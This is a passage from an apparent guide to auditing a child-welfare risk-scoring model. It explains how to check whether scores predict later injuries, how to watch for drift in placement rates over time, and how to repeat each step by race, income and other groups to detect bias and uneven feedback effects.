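An auditor should link referrals to later fractures, head injuries and deaths, and to an unrelated illness as a check on the linkage. The auditor should repeat the comparison every year for children with the same score, using the same version of the model. If placements among children who score 18 rise from 20 to 28 percent over three years while their serious injuries stay level, the agency may be responding more strongly to the score without finding more danger. Better protection could also hold injuries down as placements rise, so the auditor should look for the same pattern among children whom the agency investigated but left at home.

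#### 6. Repeat every step by group

The auditor needs data on race and ethnicity and, where possible, on income, disability and whether parents grew up in foster care. Overall results can hide large differences between groups, as Oregon's overall false-alarm rate did before the adjustment. A warning sign at this step is an entry that adds the same amount to the score in two groups but predicts fewer injuries in one of them.

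The feedback may also differ by group. Where investigation is the default above a cutoff, the auditor can estimate how many later reports an investigation causes or prevents in each group, using the method that Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey applied to injuries. The warning sign is clearly more follow-on reports per investigation in one group than in another. Small agencies will have to combine several years of data, and even then the estimates for their smallest groups may be too uncertain to use.
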